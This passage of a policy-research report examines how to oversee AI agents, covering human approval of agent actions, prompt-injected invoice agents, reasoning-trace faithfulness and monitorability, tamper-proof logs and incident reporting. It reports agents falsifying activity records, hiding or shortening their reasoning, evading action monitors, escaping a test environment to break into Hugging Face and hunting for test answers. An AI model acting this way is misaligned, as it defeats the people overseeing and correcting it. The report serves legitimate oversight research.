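Suppose one company in 20 loses money to invoice fraud each year, and disclosure reduces that by a fifth. A study with the usual 80% chance of detecting the reduction would have to follow about 7,000 companies in each group for a year. If agents pay 10% of forged test invoices and disclosure reduces this to 8%, a study with the same chance of detecting the reduction would need about 3,200 test invoices in each group. In practice it would need more, because an agent that pays one forged invoice will probably pay similar ones,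 and because the study would need enough providers to make the groups comparable.

The regulator would also have to vary the forgeries, or providers would train their agents to recognise the test. It should track how long customers take to notice a bad payment and whether they tighten the agent's permissions, because a provider can improve its score without its customers supervising the agent any better.

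The EU's timetable allows a cheaper but less reliable comparison between new and older hiring agents. From December 2027, new agents will have to meet the high-risk duties, while many older ones will remain exempt until their design changes significantly. But providers can release products early to avoid the rules, and those that do may be less careful in other ways. The duties also include human oversight and risk management, so researchers could not tell how much of any improvement came from disclosure.

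## Do people oversee agents better when they are shown more?

Disclosure helps with oversight only if the people who receive the information can use it. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) states the usual assumption that people can supervise and correct an agent if they can see how it works, what it is doing and why. The paper proposes a framework and does not test this assumption, but other researchers have run experiments on people who supervise agents.

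Whether showing people more improves their oversight depends on what they are shown. A company can tell people that AI is in use, explain how the system works, or show what an agent plans to do and what it has done. People call all of these transparency, but only the last gives a clerk evidence about a particular payment by the agent.

### Telling people that AI is in use

A use notice may change how much people trust a message or the company that sent it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour such as accepting an AI system's advice or correcting its output. The two are closely related, but people who say they trust a system may still use their own judgement, for instance because they will be held responsible for the result.

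To oversee a system well, people need to trust it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, which He and colleagues call calibrated trust. Suppose the invoice agent sends a supplier's bookkeeper 100 emails, all with the same notice at the foot, and five contain mistakes. The notice might lead the bookkeeper to check more emails, but it cannot show which five are wrong.

Researchers would therefore learn little about oversight from evidence that notices lower trust. They would have to count the mistakes people catch and the correct messages people reject, both with and without a notice.

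### Explaining how the system works

Researchers tested explanations of AI systems long before agents became common. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* and conclude that explanations often fail to improve people's understanding or decisions. They also cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. According to He and colleagues, explanations have reduced excessive reliance on AI in some settings and excessive doubt in others, but with little consistency.

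An explanation can make oversight worse by making a system look competent. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier research that an explanation is more useful when it makes the answer easier to check. For example, a link to the supplier's previous bank details would help a clerk assess a suspicious invoice much more than a general account of how language models read documents.

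Companies can also explain what a system cannot do. When Naik and colleagues interviewed builders of multi-agent systems, one participant said that companies list everything a new product can do but very rarely what it can't. The researchers recorded what builders think would help, but did not test whether people catch more errors when they are given a list of limitations.

Another participant described a "catch-22" in which businesses need transparency before they can rely on an agent in the long run, but it is rarely their main concern at first, because they want proof that the system works. A colleague added that developers usually start to think about transparency when something goes wrong. By then, a company may depend on an agent that keeps poor records. These are the views of a few people at one firm, but they suggest why customers might not demand good logs until they need them.

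### Showing what the agent plans to do

He et al. asked 248 people to work with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The experiment therefore tested the effect of involving people more than the effect of showing them more information.

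Three of the six plans had flaws, but most participants trusted the flawed ones. Only 3% to 27% of participants judged these plans correctly, depending on the task and the group. Being able to edit a plan did not help people judge it more accurately. Editing slightly improved one flawed plan, but it made the three good plans worse on average.

Checking each action helped with one task, planning a trip to Japan, in which the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the instructions. Correct results rose from 6% to 23% when participants could intervene during the work. Across all six tasks, the agent got 54% right without human involvement and 56% right when people took part in both stages, which is not a reliable difference. Taking part in both stages also required more mental effort.

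The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so its success rates are out of date. A newer model would write better plans, but people might find its remaining mistakes even harder to spot.

### Showing what the agent has done

Hossain and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether reviewers benefit from seeing more. In one of their scenarios, which resembles the invoice case, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

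Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to approve or deny 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
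| The same facts, organised around what the action would cause | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers who saw the full log approved far fewer harmful requests than those who saw the short description, which is good evidence that the right information can improve oversight. The benefit of reorganising the log is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the reorganised display reduced harmful approvals by about 8 percentage points, but the plausible range is from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about 4.

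In the hardest cases, where the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the log and the same number with the reorganised version.

The extra information also took time to read. At 38.6 seconds per payment, reviewing the invoice company's 2,000 payments a day would take more than 21 hours of work, compared with about nine hours with the short description. The company bought the agent to save labour, but it would need about three full-time clerks to review the agent's payments.

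The experiment also differs from a clerk's job in ways that probably made the reviewers more alert. They made only 12 decisions, and half the requests were harmful. If ten of the invoice company's 2,000 daily payments are bad, a clerk would see 199 good payments for every bad one.

### What happens after many approvals

A much larger test suggests that people do far worse when harmful requests are rare. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, would stop asking most users to approve individual actions and rely on an automatic check instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment behind this decision. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. In each session, the text of one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command.

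Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because interruptions make its product slower to use. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not what was being measured. The 13.6% figure is therefore a rough guide to behaviour at work, but the fall within sessions is consistent with people no longer reading requests that are almost always safe.

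Users show a similar habit in actual use, approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

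*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links this habit to damage. Weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined of agents mishandling people's files. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful reader might not have understood the danger. Some cases involved both problems. People rarely report accidents that someone prevented, so these figures cannot show how often review works.

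### Whether experienced users supervise less

An earlier study of Claude Code offers a more hopeful account. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions behind them, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

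Anthropic interprets this as users shifting, as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs attention. This is plausible, and it may be a better use of their time. However, an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study does not show how many harmful actions users missed.

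It also found that people were less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's service for software developers, people had some part in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People are therefore least likely to check each step on long tasks, which have more steps to approve. Both findings come from one company's customers, and the data on approvals and interruptions come mostly from software work. A programmer who watches code change on a screen can interrupt more easily than a finance clerk whose invoice agent runs in the background.

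### Why people miss what is on the screen

People can miss an agent's errors when they are shown too much information, as well as when they are shown too little. In the first of three small studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to use an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Participants could read the agent's record of its work, but they found such records long and repetitive. Only three people noticed the estimate, and none of them got the right answer.

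In the second study, participants often defended wrong answers by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A flowchart of the agent's steps seemed to encourage this. People who used it recognised only 39% of wrong answers, compared with 65% for those with a checklist of what a correct answer required. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of this gap.

In the third study, 12 other employees compared the ordinary record with an improved version. The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each one to the evidence. When participants found an error, it took them an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. But their overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. When they missed an error, their average confidence in their answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

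The sample was too small to measure these effects precisely, and participants could do the tasks themselves in a browser, which may have narrowed the difference in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is still worrying, because a clerk who might otherwise feel unsure about a payment and ask a colleague probably won't after seeing a row of green ticks.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people that participants could describe lapses in their supervision afterwards but might not recognise them at the time. A manager who asks clerks how well they are checking payments may therefore get an inaccurate answer.

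Even useful information can be hard to follow when an agent acts quickly. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents that operated a computer screen, with each agent's written plan shown beside its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly.

Even diligent reviewers have limited time. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 software developers who mostly spot-checked their agents' work and relied on rules of thumb. This can be sensible, because a full check sometimes takes longer than doing the task by hand. If a company gives reviewers more to read but no more time, they will have to skip something.

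### Whether better design solves the problem

Designers can reply that these failures come from poor displays and too many requests. They would give reviewers a summary instead of a log, alert them only to risky steps, or let them settle routine questions in advance.

Good summaries probably help a little. The reorganised log in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took less time to read than the full log and may have prevented some harmful approvals. But the reviewer has to trust the summary. If it leaves out the email that changed a supplier's bank details, a clerk may approve the payment faster and with more confidence than they would have with the full log.

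The evidence on showing people only the risky steps is less encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

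One group had to approve or reject each of the 18 actions. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond what the user had requested. This group still approved 46% of those seven actions, slightly more than the 40% approved by the first group.

A third group wrote its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. This group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve every step.

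These results do not rule out that fewer requests help. Eighteen decisions are too few to tire anyone, and the requests did not explain why the model had flagged an action. Some participants may also have wanted the extra help. For example, at least 84% of every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned some of the rule-writing group after random allocation had ended, which makes that group's results less certain. Still, sending people the right decisions was not enough to make them refuse the actions.

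People seem to look harder at larger decisions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. A company could therefore ask staff to review one plan instead of 50 steps. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% does not measure errors caught. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* accepted most of the flawed plans they saw.

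Software can also take over much of the checking. The automatic check that Anthropic adopted blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that this is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that the other 11% would still get through. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

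An automatic check is a form of runtime monitoring, so its success is better evidence for direct observation than for showing people extra information. The two can be combined, but people may still let through many of the problems a monitor flags. In the earlier calculation for the invoice agent, a monitor sent staff 29 alarms a day, nine of them for bad payments. If clerks approved bad payments as often as people with the reorganised log did, they would stop about seven of the nine. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about one. Seven seems more likely at first, because nearly a third of the alarms would be real, but nobody has shown that clerks would stay alert for months.

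Some of the best opportunities for oversight come before the agent starts work. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) anticipated likely failures, configured their agents to avoid them and revised plans with the agents in advance. Narrower permissions for the invoice agent would serve the same purpose. A comparison cited in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* also suggests that prevention is valuable, because the way people supervised agents had more effect on how many problem actions they faced than on how well they corrected those actions.

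Companies can also test their reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends measuring how well oversight works, and suggests a second human reviewer for actions with serious consequences. The invoice company could plant a few forged invoices each month and use software to block payment on any that a clerk approves. It would then know what share of the planted invoices its clerks catch, and could change the display or reduce their workload if that share fell.

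### An experiment that would settle it

A convincing experiment would use people who review agents' work for a living, keep harmful requests rare and last for several weeks. Researchers could randomly assign invoice clerks to see a short description of each payment, the full log, or a summary containing the same facts as the log. The researchers would plant forged invoices among the real ones and block payment of any that a clerk approved.

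The study would have to be larger than the existing ones. In the experiment with 80 volunteers, reviewers approved 32.5% of harmful requests with the full log and 24.2% with the summary. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the study would need to show each group about 460 forged invoices, compared with 120 harmful requests per group in the original. If one invoice in 100 were forged, each group would have to review about 46,000 invoices.

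This is feasible. At 35 seconds per invoice, each group would have about 450 hours of work, which 60 clerks could finish in three weeks at half an hour a day. Each clerk would make about 50 decisions a day, roughly the number after which Anthropic's testers did worst. The researchers would need somewhat more than 60 clerks per group, because a clerk who misses one forgery is likely to miss similar ones.

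Researchers should record how many forgeries clerks catch, how many legitimate payments they delay, how long each decision takes and how confident they feel. Two further groups would make the results more useful. One would review only payments flagged by software, to test whether clerks stay alert when they have fewer decisions to make. The other would receive some summaries with deliberate mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues propose, to test whether clerks check summaries against the evidence or simply believe them.

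The comparison between the first and last weeks would matter most for the law. Lawmakers would have a good case for requiring companies to show their reviewers the full log if it helped throughout. If the benefit disappeared by the third week, such a rule would achieve little unless it also limited how many decisions each reviewer had to make.

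## Can an agent's records and stated reasoning be relied on?

Disclosure and monitoring both assume that an accurate record of the agent's actions exists. The reviewers who did best in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues had such a record. If the log is wrong, a clerk can read every line and still approve a bad payment. A record's accuracy depends largely on which person or system wrote it.

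### Who writes the record

The software around an agent creates some records automatically, such as a bank's list of payments. The agent can edit other records, such as notes in a supplier register. It also gives an account of its reasons, in a reasoning trace or an explanation to a user.

| Record | Example for the invoice agent | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the surrounding system | The list of tools the agent used; the bank's list of payments | Entries may be missing, or a tool may have returned false information |
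| Open to changes by the agent | A note that a supplier confirmed its new bank account | The agent may note a check it never made, or change an older note |
| The agent's account of its reasons | A trace explaining why it accepted the invoice | The text may leave out what actually influenced the decision |

In August 2026, METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their activity records in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Every case it found was small in scale, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

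A company may also see only an edited version of an agent's reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the raw trace from the summary a provider may release in its place and from the explanation a user sees. A summary can leave out doubts and reversals, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the invoice company sees only summaries, its clerks may never learn that the raw trace included doubts about a bank account.

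### How researchers test a trace

A trace is *faithful* to the extent that the steps in it match the process that actually produced the answer. Researchers cannot easily read that process inside the model, so they usually infer it from behaviour. The best-known method is a hint test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor chose B.
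3. If the model switches to B, check whether its trace mentions the hint.

Suppose a model answers 400 questions without a hint and never chooses the answer the hint would suggest. When researchers add the hint, the model switches to that answer on 120 questions. Because a model's answers vary a little between attempts, the researchers also repeat the questions without the hint, and 20 answers switch anyway. The hint therefore caused about 100 of the changes. If the reasoning traces mention the hint in 45 of those cases, the model acknowledged its influence about 45% of the time. In the other 55, a reader would find a plausible argument for the hinted answer and no mention of the hint. The researchers learn little about faithfulness from the 280 answers that did not change, because the hint had no visible effect on them.

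For the invoice agent, the "hint" might be a line in an email claiming that the finance director has already approved the new bank account. If the agent pays because of that line but writes only that the amount matched a purchase order, a clerk who reads the trace will check the amount instead of the claimed approval.

Hint tests detect only one kind of problem. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

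- The model may settle on an answer first and write a justification afterwards. Hint tests look for this.
- It may need to write something in order to reach the answer, although the words do not reflect the work it is doing. Researchers change or delete parts of the trace and see whether the answer changes as expected.
- It may hide information in its choice of words. Researchers reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning, then see whether the model does worse.

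Unfaithful traces also occur when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary test questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one invoice is larger than another and when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that also found reasoning models substantially more faithful, though that study tested only hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user.

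### Why researchers valued traces in 2025

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and a large group of colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should try to keep reasoning traces useful for oversight. Some AI systems "think" in human language, which the researchers called a unique opportunity because a monitor can read that text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They accepted that this monitoring would miss some misbehaviour, as every other known oversight method does, and recommended using it alongside other safeguards.

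They also warned that the opportunity might not last. Many models can do only a limited amount of work before they produce each piece of text, so on a hard problem they have to write down intermediate steps and build on them. A monitor can read those steps, but it has less to read if a new design lets a model do more of the work internally or if training changes what the model writes. The paper therefore asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect traces.

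OpenAI's chief scientist was one of its authors. Constantin (2026) pointed this out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, written in September 2026 after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that raised this concern.

### What the 2026 measurements show

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at following instructions about how to write their reasoning traces. This seemed reassuring at the time, because a model that cannot control its trace should have difficulty hiding anything in it.

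Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a sharp rise in how often a model followed instructions about its reasoning trace. The test pairs an ordinary question with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told not to reason about the question at all. It filled its trace with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

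Astra's traces were also less revealing when nobody asked it to hide anything. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol mostly disappeared when both models wrote long traces, but there were exceptions. In one set of health questions, OpenAI's version of a hint changed Astra's answers, while Astra's traces gave reasons that looked independent of the hint. Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the hint's influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the traces would have missed useful evidence.

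The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI's December 2026 results show that Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. An agent that can do this could also plan some harmful actions without writing the plan down. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch off Astra's reasoning, but Astra can still keep its reasoning traces short.

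Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its traces than an earlier model. Google DeepMind found no increase in control for Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for trace length, although it considered the model harder to monitor than its predecessors. Anthropic's tests suggest that unfaithful reasoning is becoming less common in its more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so these results do not show whose traces are most reliable.

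The overall trend is still worrying. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight*, based on 25 expert interviews, that AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, AISI's tests indicated that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated" (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

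OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the change to several ordinary ways of improving models. Better initial training and some design changes help models reason without a trace, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can give them more control over their traces. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor. But if the explanation is right, traces could become less useful without any developer intending it.

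### Why imperfect traces are still worth reading

Most of the alarming results come from tests in which researchers told the model to control its trace or evade a monitor. These results show what a model can do, but they don't measure how often it would do it unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text when a task required it to reason in writing. But in some cases Astra tried to avoid monitoring simply because it knew about the monitor, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not done.

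Traces still add information. In OpenAI's tests without instructions to hide, monitors that could read traces did substantially better than those that saw only actions. Traces matter most when a harmful act looks like an honest mistake. For example, an agent that does poor work on purpose may act the same way as one that lacks the ability, but its trace may reveal the difference.

Monitoring only an agent's actions can be unreliable. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked only their actions. One was a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. With the weakest protections, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to ifeng. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly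 all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

The attack on Hugging Face offers evidence from outside such tests. METR used agents' traces to study why they joined the attack, and found that many had recognised it was outside their task. The agents showed much more interest in altering records of their actions than in disguising their reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI has said its trace-monitoring system would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. This is the company's own judgement about a hypothetical, but the explicit reasoning METR found makes it plausible.

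A suspicious trace is much stronger evidence than a clean one. Suppose ten of the invoice agent's 2,000 daily payments are bad. A monitor spots the cause in the traces of six of them, but also wrongly flags 20 good payments.

| | Payments | Bad payments | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Suspicious trace | 26 | 6 | 23% |
| Clean trace | 1,974 | 4 | 0.2% |

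A suspicious trace raises the chance that a payment is bad about 46-fold, so staff should hold the payment. A clean trace lowers that chance only by a factor of about two and a half, so the company should still run its other checks.

The monitor can fail even when it has all the information it needs. Li and colleagues asked three AI models to judge another model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. The judges saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. They chose the right label for only 42% of one model's analyses, when always guessing the most common label would have scored 53%. Across three models, they recognised only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A second human expert, given the same material, agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the material contained enough evidence to judge the analyses, and better traces would not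 help these judges much.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its traces contain information about its output. Because the model isn't rewarded for satisfying a monitor, it should have less incentive to deceive one. Three models' traces had deteriorated in different ways, and the method made all of them easier to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with ordinary traces. These results do not establish that the method would work on a model as capable as Astra.

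*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical reading of OpenAI's results, argues that within a year trace monitoring will very probably be unable to serve its current purpose. Training of the kind Bakker and Anwar propose could prove this forecast wrong. But a law written now will probably apply to several generations of models, so legislators should not assume that traces will stay as useful as they are today.

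### Records the agent cannot rewrite

The safest response is to make oversight depend less on what the agent writes. The invoice company should have separate software record each action and store the log where the agent lacks permission to edit or delete it. If the agent can change a log, investigators should give that log no more weight than the agent's own account. METR's investigation supports this rule, because some agents tried to edit the logs they could reach. Those files were not the master record, and METR detected no case of an agent altering the master record afterwards.

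A secure log can still be incomplete. Most of the transcripts METR received lacked a small part of the agent's activity. They included approximate start and end times but no time for each action. OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct the action times within the limits of the investigation, so METR had to estimate them. If companies timed and numbered each entry when it was made, an investigator could put events in order and see whether any entries were missing. A logging standard could easily require this, but the times and numbers would be very hard to add after an incident.

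Companies should also compare the log with records someone else keeps. Suppose the agent's log lists 2,000 payments worth €3,000,000, while the bank's statement lists 2,001 worth €3,008,000. Staff would know that €8,000 had left the account without being logged, even if every log entry looked normal.

This comparison would not detect the fraud in the original example, because the log and the bank statement would both correctly show a payment to the fraudster's account. Only the real supplier can confirm that it never received the money. If the company asked its larger suppliers every week for a list of unpaid invoices, it could discover the fraud within days of the due date instead of after five weeks. A payment agent is relatively easy to check this way. An agent that ranks job applicants leaves no equivalent of a bank statement, so its overseers depend more on the log and the trace.

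Developers have also begun to combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes that examine signals inside the model and ends with a human response. Such probes could provide evidence when an agent writes little, but the invoice company could not run them on a model it accesses only through a provider.

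### Disclosing pressure on the trace

Developers can also make traces less reliable by rewarding or penalising what they contain. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its trace contains a plan to cheat. The model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and stop writing about it. In either case, someone who reads only the traces would think the training had worked. Outsiders therefore need to know whether a developer trained its model this way.

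OpenAI has provided some of this information. The Astra system card says the company is "fairly confident" that no significant direct pressure of this kind was involved, and that it is still investigating why Astra gained so much control over its traces. The statement is useful, but outsiders cannot check it without access to the training records.

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish more evidence from which readers could judge the result:

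- whether qualified outsiders can see raw traces and relevant details of the model's design;
- how easily a person can read the traces;
- how faithful they are on several kinds of test, both before and after the later stages of training;
- what share of harmful behaviour monitors miss;
- how much better monitors do with traces than without them.

If faithfulness fell between the two sets of tests, that would suggest that training had damaged the traces, whatever the developer intended. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published some of this evidence by October 2026, but none had published all of it. Each item had been reported by at least one developer, so publishing the whole list appears feasible.

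Developers have reasons not to publish raw traces. Competitors could use them to train their own models, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to governments, accredited researchers and independent evaluators, as companies did when they shared traces with METR.

Candid disclosure may not be enough to protect traces. OpenAI publicised Astra's decline, drew considerable criticism and released the model anyway. It justified the release with tests in which Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a developer's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitoring. OpenAI has also promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show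 that its models are aligned, but the promise doesn't include a figure for the limit. Winter argues in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that making AI more capable must not make it harder for people to scrutinise. A regulator that agreed would need to set a measurable limit and be able to test whether a developer had crossed it.

### Measuring how far to trust a trace

Better evidence would start with more precise claims. Li and colleagues propose that anyone who claims that traces help with oversight should state what behaviour the monitor looked for, which version of the trace it saw, and which parts of the argument they tested and which they assumed. Readers would then be less likely to mistake a good score on a hint test for proof that a monitor can catch fraud.

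The most useful measurement would test the agent on its actual work. Researchers could run the invoice agent twice on the same batch of invoices in a test copy of the company's systems, adding a misleading email to one run. Because they added the email, they would know the true cause when it led the agent to change a payment. They could then give one monitor the actions, another the traces and a third both, allowing each the same number of false alarms. Comparing how many bad payments each monitor caught would show how much the traces helped.

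Suppose a monitor with access to an agent's traces catches 90% of the bad payments made by the current model. If it would catch only 80% of those made by the next model, researchers would need about 200 bad payments from each model to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the drop. Collecting that many is harder with better agents, because they make fewer mistakes. Astra resisted 99.79% of the hidden instructions in one of OpenAI's tests, and at that rate researchers would need about 95,000 misleading emails to produce 200 failures. Software could run that many tests, but researchers would probably also use subtler influences that succeed more often.

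The tests would also have to look like ordinary work. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, Astra's traces showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to ifeng, AISI found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored. Researchers should therefore compare results from cases with and without signs of test awareness, although a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

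An outside body with access to raw traces should repeat the measurement for every major model, with and without instructing the model to evade the monitor. If monitors with traces still caught many more bad payments than monitors without them, regulators would have good reason to require developers to preserve traces. If the advantage disappeared, companies would have to rely on independent records and tighter permissions, and stop giving agents work that these safeguards could not make safe.

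## Do incident-reporting rules catch agent failures?

Incident-reporting rules are meant to make companies disclose what their logs contain, since even an accurate log doesn't help anyone outside the company until someone reports it. The first serious test of these rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from the environment where the company was evaluating their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The public heard about it within days, but only because both companies chose to announce it.

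### How the break-in became public

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of its infrastructure over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company was the first to find the intrusion and had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, which had been looking for the answers to the test. A week later it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. More details followed in August, first at a security conference and then in a technical report.

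The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but the technical report showed that the trouble had started much earlier. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The table below lists four occasions on which OpenAI reports that its staff noticed something. For each, it shows when a report would have been due if a law had required one, using the deadlines in New York and Illinois (72 hours), a federal bill (7 days) and California (15 days).

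| What OpenAI staff noticed | Due in 72 hours | Due in 7 days | Due in 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May: an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | 29 May | 2 June | 10 June |
| 27 June: suspicious network activity, which staff traced to a hacking test | 30 June | 4 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: agents had taken control of an internal software service | 8 July | 12 July | 20 July |
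| 19 July: the activity that OpenAI later linked to Hugging Face | 22 July | 26 July | 3 August |

A report on the first signal would have reached an authority a month before the break-in, even under California's slow deadline. If the reporting period had started on 5 July, only the 72-hour deadline would have fallen before the break-in, on the day the agents got onto the public internet.

An authority might have done nothing with such a report, or never received one. On 27 June the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered. A legal duty to report would have helped only if it had covered what junior staff had seen, before anyone senior recognised it as serious.

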